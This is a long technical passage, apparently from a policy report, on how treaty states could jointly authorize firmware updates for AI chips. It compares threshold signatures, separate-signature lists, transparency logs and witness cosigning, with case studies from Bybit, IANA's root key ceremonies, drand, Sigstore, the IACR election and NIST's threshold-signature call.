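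The security company Sygnia found the altered script stored in the signers' browsers but found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems (report quoted in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*). DL News reported that Verichains investigated independently and reached the same conclusions.

Three people gave the wallet valid, separate signatures, so the thieves didn't need to steal a key or exploit a flaw in the signature scheme. With a joint key, the same three people would have contributed valid signature shares. Neither design protects signers who approve the wrong data. Requiring three people added little security because all three relied on the same website.

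Seven states that each built the firmware and loaded their own copy into their own signing device would not share such a website. But they would have the same weakness if a treaty secretariat sent them all the file and its expected hash, or if they all bought their signing devices from one supplier.

Rivas and colleagues also blame the wallet's flexibility. It could run arbitrary programs, although Bybit needed only simple transfers. A device could have displayed those in readable form. A treaty's signing device could accept only firmware updates, policy updates and extensions. It could show a policy update in plain words, such as a new limit on training computation. For firmware it can show only a hash, so the official still depends on the state's own build.

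BlockSec (2026) reports that in April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, after misleading two of its five authorized signers into approving transactions in advance. Ordinary transactions on the network Drift uses expire after roughly 90 seconds, but these used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*. Setting a date after which chips won't install an update would limit how long a mistaken approval could harm states.

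### A second update for chosen chips

Careful review protects officials from being tricked, but it doesn't stop states from cheating on purpose. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any five states could sign a second, more lenient version 44 and install it only in their own data centers. The chips would accept it because the signature would be valid.

Governments have already sought special firmware for specific devices. *Contour* (2017) recounts how a US court ordered Apple in 2016 to write and sign firmware that would disable security measures on a phone the FBI wanted to unlock.

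If someone found a copy of the secret update, an ordinary threshold signature wouldn't show which of the 21 possible groups of five had signed it. A list of separate signatures or an accountable threshold signature would identify the signers, which might deter some states. But this helps only if someone finds a copy, and the copy might never leave a secret data center.

Inspectors could ask chips to prove which version they run. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could claim some of its chips were lost in transit and then run them somewhere else.

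### Signing devices that number their signatures

Aarne and Petrie suggest another remedy, in which each state keeps its signing key inside a guarantee processor. That processor would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed, and would not sign conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research.

Suppose five of the seven devices sign the official version 44 as number 12. A secret file with the same number also needs five signatures, but only two devices haven't yet used number 12, so at least three states would have to make their own devices sign it twice. Under a 3-of-5 rule, only one would have to. If the group numbered its secret file 13 instead, the next official update would be number 14, and the excluded states would notice the gap, though perhaps not for three months.

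A working prototype comes close to this. Möller (2025), in *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey*, programmed an open-source USB security device to sign successive states of a public log. The device stores the last state it signed and rejects any new one that contradicts it. Signing takes about 0.7 seconds. But Möller acknowledges that an attacker with physical access could copy the device's memory and restore it later, erasing its record of anything signed in between.

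A state always has physical access to its own signing device, and it could use a backup of its key on another machine to sign without the counter. As with the erasure of old shares, the other states would have to trust hardware that its owner controls. Serial numbers seem more useful against a rogue official or an intruder than against a government.

### A public log that chips check

The chip is a better place to enforce the rule, because the flexHEG enclosure already has to protect it from its owner. The chip could refuse any update that doesn't appear in a transparency log, a public list designed so that anyone can detect deleted or altered entries. Five states could still sign a lenient ruleset, but the other two could see it before any chip ran it.

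The log's entries form the leaves of a hash tree, as the one-time keys do in LMS. The operator signs the root of the tree together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. To prove that an update is in a log of a million entries, its sender attaches the checkpoint and 20 neighboring hashes totaling 640 bytes.

A small open-source device called ArmoredWitness already works this way. ArmoredWitness' *Transparency* explains that each firmware file comes with a log proof and a manifest, which lists the exact source version, compiler version, build settings and expected hash. At every start, the bootloader checks the operating system's proof, and the operating system then checks the application's proof. A separate program monitors the log, rebuilds each new entry from source, and reports any hash that doesn't match.

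That last step matters because a log entry may contain only a hash. If five states logged the hash of a secret file, the other two would know that the file existed but not what it did. The treaty would have to require every entry to come with source code and build instructions, so that all seven states could rebuild the file.

The factory could also ship chips that skip the log check. ArmoredWitness provides a tool that extracts the firmware installed on its own devices and compares it with the log (ArmoredWitness' *Device Firmware Verification Tool*). Inspectors would need a similar tool for AI chips and would have to test a random sample from the factory.

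### Who watches the log

A dishonest log operator could keep two versions of the list, showing a chip the one with the secret update and everyone else the one without it. Internet-connected devices can try to detect this by comparing what they have received, but *Contour* explains that an attacker who controls the connection can block the comparison. A hostile data center always controls its chips' connections. The malicious update could also turn the comparison off.

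*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed that devices accept a statement only if enough independent witnesses have also signed it. A witness checks that the log has only grown since the last checkpoint, and it can refuse to sign if two different files have the same version number. It doesn't judge whether an update is good. The device checks the witnesses' signatures without contacting anyone.

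CoSi, a system by Syta and colleagues, collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into one. The ROS attack later broke its signature scheme, but a treaty wouldn't need thousands of witnesses. Syta and colleagues note that ordinary separate signatures are practical for tens of witnesses, or perhaps a few hundred.

The seven states could act as the witnesses themselves. To expose a group of five, however, the chip would have to require six witness signatures, so that at least one came from outside the group. Any two states could then block every update by refusing to witness it, whereas under the 5-of-7 rule blocking an update was supposed to take three.

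Outside organizations would make better witnesses. If 15 universities, companies and standards bodies served as witnesses, the chip could require signatures from eight of them. Cheating states would then have to control eight witnesses to hide an update, and eight would have to refuse to sign to block an update. No bloc should host eight or more, because governments can pressure organizations in their own territory.

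This solution undermines the case for a joint key, which rests mainly on leaving the boot code unchanged. A chip that verifies log proofs and counts eight witness signatures needs new boot code anyway, and could use the same code to count the states' signatures. The addition is fairly small. Möller's library for checking proofs has 1,374 lines of code, not counting the underlying cryptography.

For chips whose boot code can't change, Möller built a second prototype, a device that checks that a file is in the log before signing it. Signing takes about 15 seconds, and the chip receives an ordinary signature. But five cheating states could move their shares to devices that don't perform the check, so the objection to serial numbers applies here too.

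### What an offline chip can and can't check

A chip without a network connection can check everything that arrives with the update, including the states' approval, the log proof, the witnesses' signatures, the version number and the expiry date. *Getting started*, the guide to the Sigsum log system, reports that obtaining a proof takes around ten seconds online and that verifying it needs no connection. The software library *boot-transparency* can also check log proofs offline when a computer starts.

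The chip can't learn about anything that happened after the checkpoint it received, so its owner could keep using old rules until they expired. But secretly extending those rules would no longer work, because the extension would also have to appear in the log.

The states could shorten the delay by requiring a fresh checkpoint every month, with proof that the chip's current ruleset is the latest entry. The proof is simple because the checkpoint includes the number of entries in the log. Petrie and Aarne describe data diodes, one-way links that could deliver such messages without letting any data leave the building. Under this rule, chips would be at most a month behind, but they would stop working if the log or too many witnesses stopped responding. The log's operator could therefore lock every data center.

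These deadlines also depend on the chip's clock. If an owner can slow the clock, the chip will treat old rules and checkpoints as current for longer. A checkpoint dated later than the clock's time would reveal the slowdown, but the owner can withhold new checkpoints. The enclosure therefore has to protect the clock as well as the processor.

A log also makes it easier for states to show that they haven't authorized anything else. If all chips refuse to run unlogged files, even signed ones, the states don't need evidence from every device that holds their keys.

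This holds only while chips still check the log. If the check were in ordinary firmware, five states could publish an update that removed it, install that update on their own chips, and keep all later updates secret. ArmoredWitness puts its first check in a bootloader that the device's updater can't change. On an AI chip, the check would belong in the root of trust, and designers would have to decide before manufacture whose witness signatures the chip will always require, or who may replace those witnesses.

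## How shared keys have fared among independent organizations

Independent organizations and volunteers have shared control over important keys since at least 2010. Four of their systems resemble parts of a treaty design.

| | Who takes part | Rule | What they do together | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Entropy | 15 organizations | More than half the servers | Make a threshold BLS signature | Every 3 seconds on one network |
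| Internet root key | 7 officers at each of two sites | 3-of-7 | Switch on a device that holds the whole key | Four times a year |
| Sigstore | 5 keyholders | 3-of-5 | Sign separately | Two or three times a year, plus emergencies |
| IACR election | 3 trustees | 3-of-3, later 2-of-3 | Decrypt the result | Once per election |

None of the four has rival governments as signers or signs firmware for an adversary's hardware. The closest idea in Ansari's survey of chip governance, joint government approval of large training runs, had no prototype.

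### drand's automatic signatures

The League of Entropy runs drand, a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals. The League announced the production network in August 2020 (League of Entropy, 2020). Its founders included the internet company Cloudflare, the security company Kudelski and two universities. By July 2026 the League had 15 member organizations and asked applicants for experience in running critical infrastructure (drand, *Join us as a partner!*).

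The members' servers first create a shared key with a DKG, as Cloudflare's *Cryptographic Background* explains. In each round, the servers make a threshold BLS signature on an agreed message, and the SHA-256 hash of that signature is the random number. Each message has only one valid BLS signature under a given key, so the servers can't change the number by choosing whose contributions to combine. According to the drand documentation, k must be more than half the number of servers.

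One of the League's networks, quicknet, produces a random number every three seconds. It makes as many signatures in a minute as states that sign quarterly would make in five years. After a stall, its servers make up missed rounds at one every two seconds, so they would need two hours to catch up from a one-hour stall. Applications can usually wait for a late random number, but a chip may lock if its ruleset expires before a new one is signed.

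drand is good evidence that independent organizations can run threshold signatures for years while their membership changes. In January 2021, drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021) described a quarterly cycle of voting on and admitting new members. The Polytechnic University of Catalonia joined in July 2025, according to Randamu (2025), the company that maintains drand. The funding plan in League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* schedules a resharing for every quarter of 2026.

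The League has also had to retire a network. In 2023 it found that the signature function on its fastnet network didn't comply with the published specification. Resharing couldn't correct this, so the members voted to launch quicknet with a compliant function and give users several months to move, as drand (2023) explained. They planned to stop fastnet in December 2023 and meanwhile cut it from 21 servers to 14 and lowered its threshold from 11 to 8, so six servers rather than ten could fail without stopping the network. Software developers can switch to a new network by changing their settings, but the owner of an AI chip couldn't correct a similar mistake in the chip's root of trust.

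The comparison with states is weakest where people have to make decisions, because drand's servers sign automatically. No official reviews a file, and no member gains much by withholding a signature. The network's reliability also doesn't show that its members have never cheated. On quicknet, the message depends only on the round's number, so any group of k members could secretly compute next year's random numbers today, and nobody could tell from the published signatures. If five states secretly signed a second ruleset under a 5-of-7 rule, it would be just as hard to detect.

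### Officers who unlock the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and signatures protect its answers from forgery. The chain of signatures begins with a single key for the root zone, the top level of the system. Servers called resolvers store the public half of this key and check answers against it, much as chips would check updates against a joint public key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, manages the private half through its IANA department.

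Four times a year, IANA holds a signing ceremony at one of two secure sites, in California and Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to insert their smartcards before a hardware security module will sign. The officers can't work for ICANN or for Verisign, which handles the root zone's day-to-day signing. The cards stay at the site in safe-deposit boxes, and the officers keep the keys to the boxes, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in the policy, so the security depends on the boxes, the safes and the people watching.

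The officers share access to the key, but the module holds the whole private key and makes an ordinary signature. Anyone who extracted the key from the module could sign without the officers. With FROST, an attacker would instead need shares from k separate devices.

IANA does mathematically split one secret, the key that encrypts the backups of its signing key. Seven other volunteers hold shares of this key, and any five of them can reconstruct it. Each year they must prove that they still have their shares. A treaty group could copy this practice by having every state take part in a test signature once a year.

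The 21 officers and share holders come from many countries. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists one current share holder from China and two from the United States, as well as a Russian who served as an officer from 2010 to 2023. Four of the 21 have served since 2010. This shows that people from rival states can guard a key together for years. But they volunteer as members of the internet's technical community and don't represent their governments, so none of them holds a national veto.

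### When the safe wouldn't open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in California, staff found a faulty lock on one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that the delay would not interrupt the service and that the ceremony could move to Virginia if necessary. Repairs began on 14 February. The next day, Davies (2020) reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed. He set the ceremony for 4 p.m. local time that day, three days later than planned.

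Two months later, the pandemic caused a harder problem by preventing the officers from traveling. IANA considered using their cards without them, either by having the officers send in their box keys or by drilling the boxes open. Sergey Myasoedov objected on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. IANA had drilled boxes before, when two officers resigned, and IANA (2020) noted that it had designed the sites to work without the minimum number of officers in a disaster.

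In the end, four officers handed their credentials to ICANN staff and followed the ceremony remotely, according to Mirjam Kühne. ICANN had different employees hold the credentials, but the device needed only three cards, so for a time ICANN's staff alone held enough credentials to activate it. The officers accepted this because they trusted ICANN and the public could watch the ceremony online. Rival states would be unlikely to hand their cards to the state hosting the device.

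Seven people attended in person on 23 April and made nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, following the plan in ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. States could also sign several extensions of a ruleset at one meeting and release them one at a time. This would protect them from a lockdown if travel became impossible, but whoever held the unreleased extensions could prolong the rules after some states had changed their minds. Under IANA's policy, the operator addresses the same risk by storing future signatures securely until they are due.

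The hardware caused a longer delay. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (April 2023) reported that the maker of its security modules was leaving the business. The modules couldn't export a private key to another manufacturer's. IANA generated a new root key that year but had to retire it, because the manufacturer's support for the modules would have ended while the key was still in use. It bought modules from a different company and generated a replacement key in 2024. A treaty group could face the same problem if all its members relied on one supplier. If the members chose modules from different suppliers, one supplier's exit would affect only some of the shares or keys.

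### Replacing a key that millions of resolvers trust

IANA has replaced the root key twice. It scheduled the first change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year because data from resolvers suggested that some hadn't installed the new key. The data were unreliable, and some resolvers reported keys that had never existed. The change went ahead in October 2018 with a few disruptions.

IANA originally planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic and the switch to new modules delayed the second change until 2026. Wessels and Arends (2026) describe this change in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The new public key first appeared in the root zone in January 2025. A resolver that sees a new key with a valid signature waits 30 days before trusting it, which gives people time to notice an unexpected key. After about 500 days, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that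 report their keys had the new one.

The root zone switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, 21 months after the key's publication. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had finished as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

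These changes show that a large population of devices can move to a new key, given enough time, but that some devices always lag behind. About 3.5 percent of the reporting resolvers still had the original 2010 key in July 2026, seven years after IANA revoked it. An administrator whose resolver missed the change can install the new key by hand, and has good reason to, because lookups fail without it. The owner of an AI chip might prefer the old key, especially if former holders could still use it to sign lenient rules.

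The 30-day wait could protect chips from a thief who signs a false replacement key, but only if a warning can reach the chips before the wait ends. A chip in an isolated data center would install the false key after 30 days unless the attached update also had to appear in a public log.

### Sigstore's five keyholders

The Update Framework (TUF), a set of procedures for distributing software updates securely, counts separate signatures. Its root file lists the trusted public keys and the threshold, which is the number of signatures required. Operators choose the number of keys and the threshold. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* describes an implementation in which every root keyholder must sign during the initial setup, but later changes need only enough signatures to meet the threshold.

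Sigstore, a service that helps open-source developers sign their software, uses the framework to protect its trusted certificates. Five people from different companies and universities each keep a signing key on a hardware token. They created the first keys during a live stream, and all five signed the first root file, according to the plan in Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root*. As of 2024, Sigstore required three of the five signatures by default.

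The keyholders don't have to meet or sign at the same time. According to the Sigstore keyholder manual, they should be available for two or three scheduled signings a year and for unexpected ones, and should either take their tokens on longer trips or warn the others. States would probably keep their signing devices in vaults instead of travelling with them, but the process is otherwise close to the list of separate signatures in the flexHEG proposal.

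Replacing a keyholder takes one new root file. Suppose D leaves and F joins. The new file lists A, B, C, E and F, and software accepts it only if it has valid signatures from three keyholders on the old list and three on the new one. A, B and C are on both lists, so their signatures are enough and D can't block the change.

The framework also deals with devices that have missed several changes. They fetch the root files in order and check each one against the file before it. A chip that spent five years in a warehouse while its approvers changed once a year would need five files. If each file has three ML-DSA-87 signatures and five public keys, they would total about 134 kilobytes. This weakens the case for using a joint key to help chips that have missed updates.

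Sigstore's *Security model* describes the keyholders as a rotating group, but they don't appear to serve fixed terms. A January 2023 proposal to evaluate term limits was still open on the Sigstore project page in 2024. A treaty would need firmer rules, since a state could object to losing its seat.

Sigstore's keyholders all contribute to the same project and want its updates to arrive. Its users want them too, and any who don't can replace the root file on their own computers. Sigstore therefore shows that a 3-of-5 list is practical to operate, but not that it can bind a device's owner.

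### The election that nobody could decrypt

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios, an online system in which voters encrypt their ballots. In 2025, three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three had to cooperate to obtain the result. The association required this so that no two trustees could read votes or decide the outcome by themselves.

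Voting ended on 16 November. One of the trustees, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could decrypt the result. Yung is an expert on this subject and co-wrote the 1991 paper on mobile attackers that led to share refreshing. The association called the loss an honest mistake in a statement quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025). It reran the election from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025).

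Graham Turner reports that for the second vote, the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures, and that Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, who had resigned as trustee. The votes could now be decrypted even if one key was lost, but any two trustees could decrypt them together, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested a 3-of-5 threshold instead, which would have stopped two trustees from decrypting votes together and still worked if two keys were lost.

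The same trade-off applies to signing keys. Suppose each of five states has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its key or share, with no backup or replacement. Over ten years, a 5-of-5 group has about a 40 percent chance of losing the ability to sign, compared with less than 1 percent for a 3-of-5 group.

The cryptographers could repeat their election within five weeks because the voters could vote again. States that lost a 5-of-5 key fused into their chips would have no such remedy. IACR's members also had little reason to doubt Yung's account, but a state that opposed a new ruleset could claim to have lost its share of the key, and the others might be unable to disprove it.

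## Standards and certification for threshold schemes

When states write their own joint-signing software, their programs have to agree on every detail. In FROST, each holder hashes the whole list of commitments to get the binding factors. If one state's program sorted that list by holder number and another's sorted it by time of arrival, they would calculate different factors and every session would fail. A published specification settles such details in advance and gives outside experts a single design to attack. Governments also tend to require certified devices for important keys, and certification means testing a device against published standards.

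RFC 9591 specifies FROST signing, but it is an informational document and leaves out key generation. NIST has a broader program that covers both signing and key generation.

### NIST's call for threshold schemes

The program began in March 2019 with *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report in which Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) asked whether a standard should specify particular techniques or only what a scheme has to achieve. They also named testing and validation as major concerns. In July 2020, NIST published a roadmap with one track for threshold schemes inside a single device and another for schemes with several parties. NIST cautioned in the roadmap that "standards" didn't necessarily mean Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), its most formal kind.

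NIST published the final call on 20 January 2026, after two public drafts. The call has two classes. Class N covers algorithms that NIST has specified, such as ECDSA, EdDSA and ML-DSA. Threshold signing schemes in this class must produce signatures that the standard verification procedure accepts. Class S covers algorithms that NIST hasn't specified but that are easier to distribute among several parties or have some other advantage, such as BLS.

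The signing procedure may differ from the standard. EdDSA derives its nonce from the key and the message, while FROST picks its nonces at random. Brandão and Peralta allow both methods because the same verifier accepts the resulting signatures, and they note that random nonces can make threshold signing much more efficient.

Each team first previews its plans in a talk and a document of about six pages. It then submits a package with a full specification, open-source code, performance measurements and a list of related patents. NIST offered three rounds of previews and originally asked for complete packages by 19 October 2026.

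That schedule has slipped. Regenscheid (2025) announced in *MPTS Workshop and Preview Writeups* that a lapse in US government funding had postponed the opening workshop from November 2025 to January 2026. NIST moved the deadline for the third round of previews from June to August, and the last talks took place on 13 October. As of 20 November, NIST had not set a deadline for packages.

*MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2026) describes the call as "not a competition for selection of a standard". NIST will collect the packages as reference material, invite public analysis, and publish a report, which it planned for about 2027. The report may recommend further steps, and any standard would have to come from one of those steps.

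NIST's post-quantum competition took almost eight years, from the call in December 2016 to the first standards in August 2024. If a threshold standard took half as long after a 2027 report, it would arrive in 2031, about four years before NIST plans to disallow elliptic-curve signatures. A standard for FROST or threshold ECDSA might therefore come too late to matter for new chips.

### Sixty previews

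By November 2026, NIST had listed 60 previews: 26 from the first round, 10 from the second and 24 from the third. Forty of them concern signatures.

| Type of signature | Previews | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 9 | CGGMP, DKLs, Twig |
| Schnorr, including EdDSA | 6 | FROST, Gargos |
| Both ECDSA and Schnorr | 2 | RedETA, Stoats |
| ECDSA, RSA and ML-DSA | 1 | SplitKey |
| Pairing-based | 2 | tBLS, TapTop and Robot |
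| ML-DSA | 3 | Mithril, Quorus, TALUS |
| Other lattice-based | 9 | Hermine, Tanuki |
| Hash-based | 2 | Haystack, TALH |
| Based on codes, isogenies or multivariate equations | 4 | LEAST, Vinaigrette |
| Other | 2 | TSitH, Pilaf |

Of the 40, 24 are at least partly in Class N. Eight report patents or pending patents that may apply, but FROST isn't one of them.

The previews vary widely in maturity. Three propose threshold signatures based on HAWK, UOV or MAYO, which NIST hasn't standardized even for a single signer. According to HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review*, the next round of review for those algorithms should take about two years. Others are already changing under scrutiny. Researchers published a key-recovery attack on an earlier version of TALUS, and in September the TALUS team revised the slides from its July talk to show an updated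 defense (NIST's *TCPT2* (2026)).

One second-round preview deals only with delivering messages. Its designers at the company Dfns argue that teams who build their own delivery layer easily make mistakes that put the whole system at risk. Their protocol makes the participants agree on who is taking part and gives every session a unique number. The worst the coordinator can do is stop a session. States would need a shared specification for this layer too, because two correct FROST programs can't work together if they package their messages differently.

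### What the designers have to show

Teams submitting a threshold scheme to NIST's Threshold Call must prove that it keeps its key secret and prevents forgery even when some key-share holders actively cheat. They need only give a technical argument for security against an adaptive attacker, who chooses which holders to corrupt while the protocol runs. Brandão (2025) explained in *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call* that NIST wants to exclude "pathological protocols" that are proven secure against attackers who choose those holders in advance but would leak the key to an adaptive attacker.

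Suppose a network of 1,000 holders publicly picks ten at random and splits the signing key among them, so that all ten pieces are needed to sign. An attacker who already controls 100 holders before the selection has less than one chance in ten billion of controlling all ten. An adaptive attacker waits for the announcement and then breaks into those ten. The difference between these attackers matters much less when five states each hold a share permanently.

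Teams must also state a separate threshold for each security property, such as preventing forgery or keeping the group able to sign, and explain what happens if it is exceeded. Treaty negotiators could use these thresholds directly.

The call allows two things that would be risky for states, so a treaty would need stricter rules on both. First, designers can treat availability as non-critical, so a scheme can qualify even if one dishonest holder can stop every session. Second, they can produce a quantum-resistant signature through a protocol that isn't itself quantum-resistant, on the assumption that nobody has a quantum computer while the protocol runs. But a spy who recorded the messages could decrypt them years later.

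### Industry asks for more speed

In August 2025, 13 people from companies, universities and industry groups asked the US government to move faster on threshold signatures. In Fireblocks' *Call for U.S. Guidelines on Advanced Digital Security* (2025), they requested a NIST Special Publication within 12 months and its incorporation into the FIPS standards within 18. They wanted guidelines for ECDSA, EdDSA and BLS first, without waiting for quantum-resistant schemes.

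The signatories included the cryptographers Dan Boneh of Stanford, Ran Canetti of Boston University and Yehuda Lindell of Coinbase. Others came from Google Cloud, the Ethereum Foundation, the stablecoin company Circle, and the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group. Several of these organizations sell or audit threshold-signing systems, so they had a commercial interest as well as relevant experience.

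They argued that companies already used these schemes to transfer trillions of dollars, but that without official standards, banks hesitated to adopt them or risked choosing inferior versions. They also saw "wide alignment on established approaches". Three months later, Varlakov disclosed the step missing from the CGGMP21 paper, an omission that let one malicious signer rebuild the key. If NIST had quickly based a standard on that paper, it might have copied the omission. Still, companies were using the flawed protocol without a standard, and a formal review might have found the error sooner.

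The 12 months have passed, and the threshold program's own list of publications contains no Special Publication (NIST).

### Certifying one device at a time

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for certifying cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs with a defined boundary. An accredited laboratory tests whether the module implements approved algorithms correctly, controls who can use it and protects its keys. NIST and its Canadian partner agency then issue a certificate.

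If five states each kept a share of a FROST key in a certified module, each certificate could cover that module's access controls, random number generator and tamper resistance. It wouldn't cover the FROST calculation, because NIST hasn't approved FROST. Even together, the five certificates wouldn't show that the shares belonged to a 5-of-5 key, or that no state had kept a copy of another's share.

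The guidance for laboratories doesn't fill this gap. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) describes changes to this guidance from July 2023 to 20 November 2026, and none of them mentions threshold signing. FIPS 140-3 does have rules for an older kind of key splitting, in which several officers each enter one component of a key and the module then assembles the whole key, as Shamir's check-signing device did.

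Certification rules can also lag behind a new standard. NIST standardized LMS and XMSS in October 2020 but didn't issue guidance specifically for those schemes until July 2024. But it added self-test rules for ML-DSA on the day it published that standard.

Testing threshold software is also harder than testing ordinary signing software. A laboratory can test an ordinary module by giving it a known key and message and comparing the result with the expected signature. It could test one FROST holder the same way by fixing the nonces and the other holders' commitments, as the test vectors in RFC 9591 do. But many of the fatal flaws in threshold ECDSA were missing checks on other participants' messages. The flawed software produced correct signatures as long as every participant was honest, so a laboratory would also have to send it malformed messages and confirm that it rejected them.

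A NIST certificate might not be enough for the United States. NIST's standards apply to federal systems that don't handle national security information, and a device that holds a treaty share would probably fall under NSA's rules instead. NSA has no generally approved threshold scheme.

If each state signs an update separately, its module makes an ordinary signature of a kind laboratories already test. The United States could certify its module under American rules and China could certify its own under Chinese rules, without either showing its design to the other's laboratories.

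### SM2 and threshold signing

Parties that share a joint key must all use the same signature algorithm. China's chosen algorithm is SM2, an elliptic-curve signature scheme it published in 2010. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC added SM2 to their digital signature standard in 2018, so it is recognized internationally for use by a single signer. But code written for ECDSA or EdDSA cannot verify SM2 signatures.

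Like an ECDSA signature, an SM2 signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer adds the message's hash to a number taken from the nonce's public value to get r, then computes

s = (nonce + r) / (1 + private key) − r.

With the toy key 7 and the nonce 4, the public value is 16, which is 5 modulo 11. If the hash is 1, then r = 6. Dividing by 8 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 7, so s = 10 × 7 − 6 = 64 ≡ 9 (mod 11).

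Threshold SM2 is somewhat simpler than threshold ECDSA but harder than FROST. ECDSA divides by the nonce, which changes with every signature, while SM2 divides by 1 plus the private key, which stays the same. SM2 key holders can therefore compute the inverse once, when they create the key, and keep shares of it. For each signature, they must still multiply this secret inverse by the secret nonce, whereas FROST never multiplies two secrets.

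Chinese researchers have published threshold versions of SM2 for more than a decade, including two-party designs in which a phone and a server sign together. Class S of NIST's call is open to algorithms like SM2, but none of the short descriptions of the 60 previews mentions SM2.

SM2 is as vulnerable to quantum computers as ECDSA, so the choice of its successor matters more for new chips. In February 2025, a Chinese standards institute invited proposals worldwide for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and ciphers. If China chooses something other than ML-DSA or LMS, designers will need time to develop and test a threshold version of it. States that wanted a joint key sooner would probably have to use an American standard.

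### Whether one country's standard can serve a treaty

NIST's process is open to foreigners. Its January workshop drew more than 600 registrations from over 50 countries, and one speaker came from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (NIST's *MPTS 2026* (2026)). In July, Yingjie Lyu of Shandong University presented Twig. Chinese experts can therefore examine the schemes in detail and help design them.

Openness may not overcome older suspicions about NIST's standards. In 2006, NIST standardized Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NSA had promoted. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that NSA had put a backdoor in it. ISO and IEC had included the generator in one of their own standards, so an international standard isn't guaranteed to be secure either.

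As of 2025, no ISO or IEC standard specified a threshold signature scheme. The two bodies had standardized secret sharing and some methods of multiparty computation. Engineers could build a threshold signature scheme from these components, but schemes designed independently would probably be incompatible.

States could write a complete specification without waiting for a standards body and put it in a technical annex to the treaty. The annex could use RFC 9591 for signing and add rules for key generation, message delivery, resharing and failed sessions. Each state could write its own program from the annex and test it against the others'. The tests should include malformed messages and repeated nonces. Before creating a real key, the states could publish the annex and pay independent cryptographers from several countries to attack it.

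The annex would be much shorter for a list of separate signatures. It would set the file format, accepted algorithms and rules for counting votes, and refer to existing standards for the signatures.
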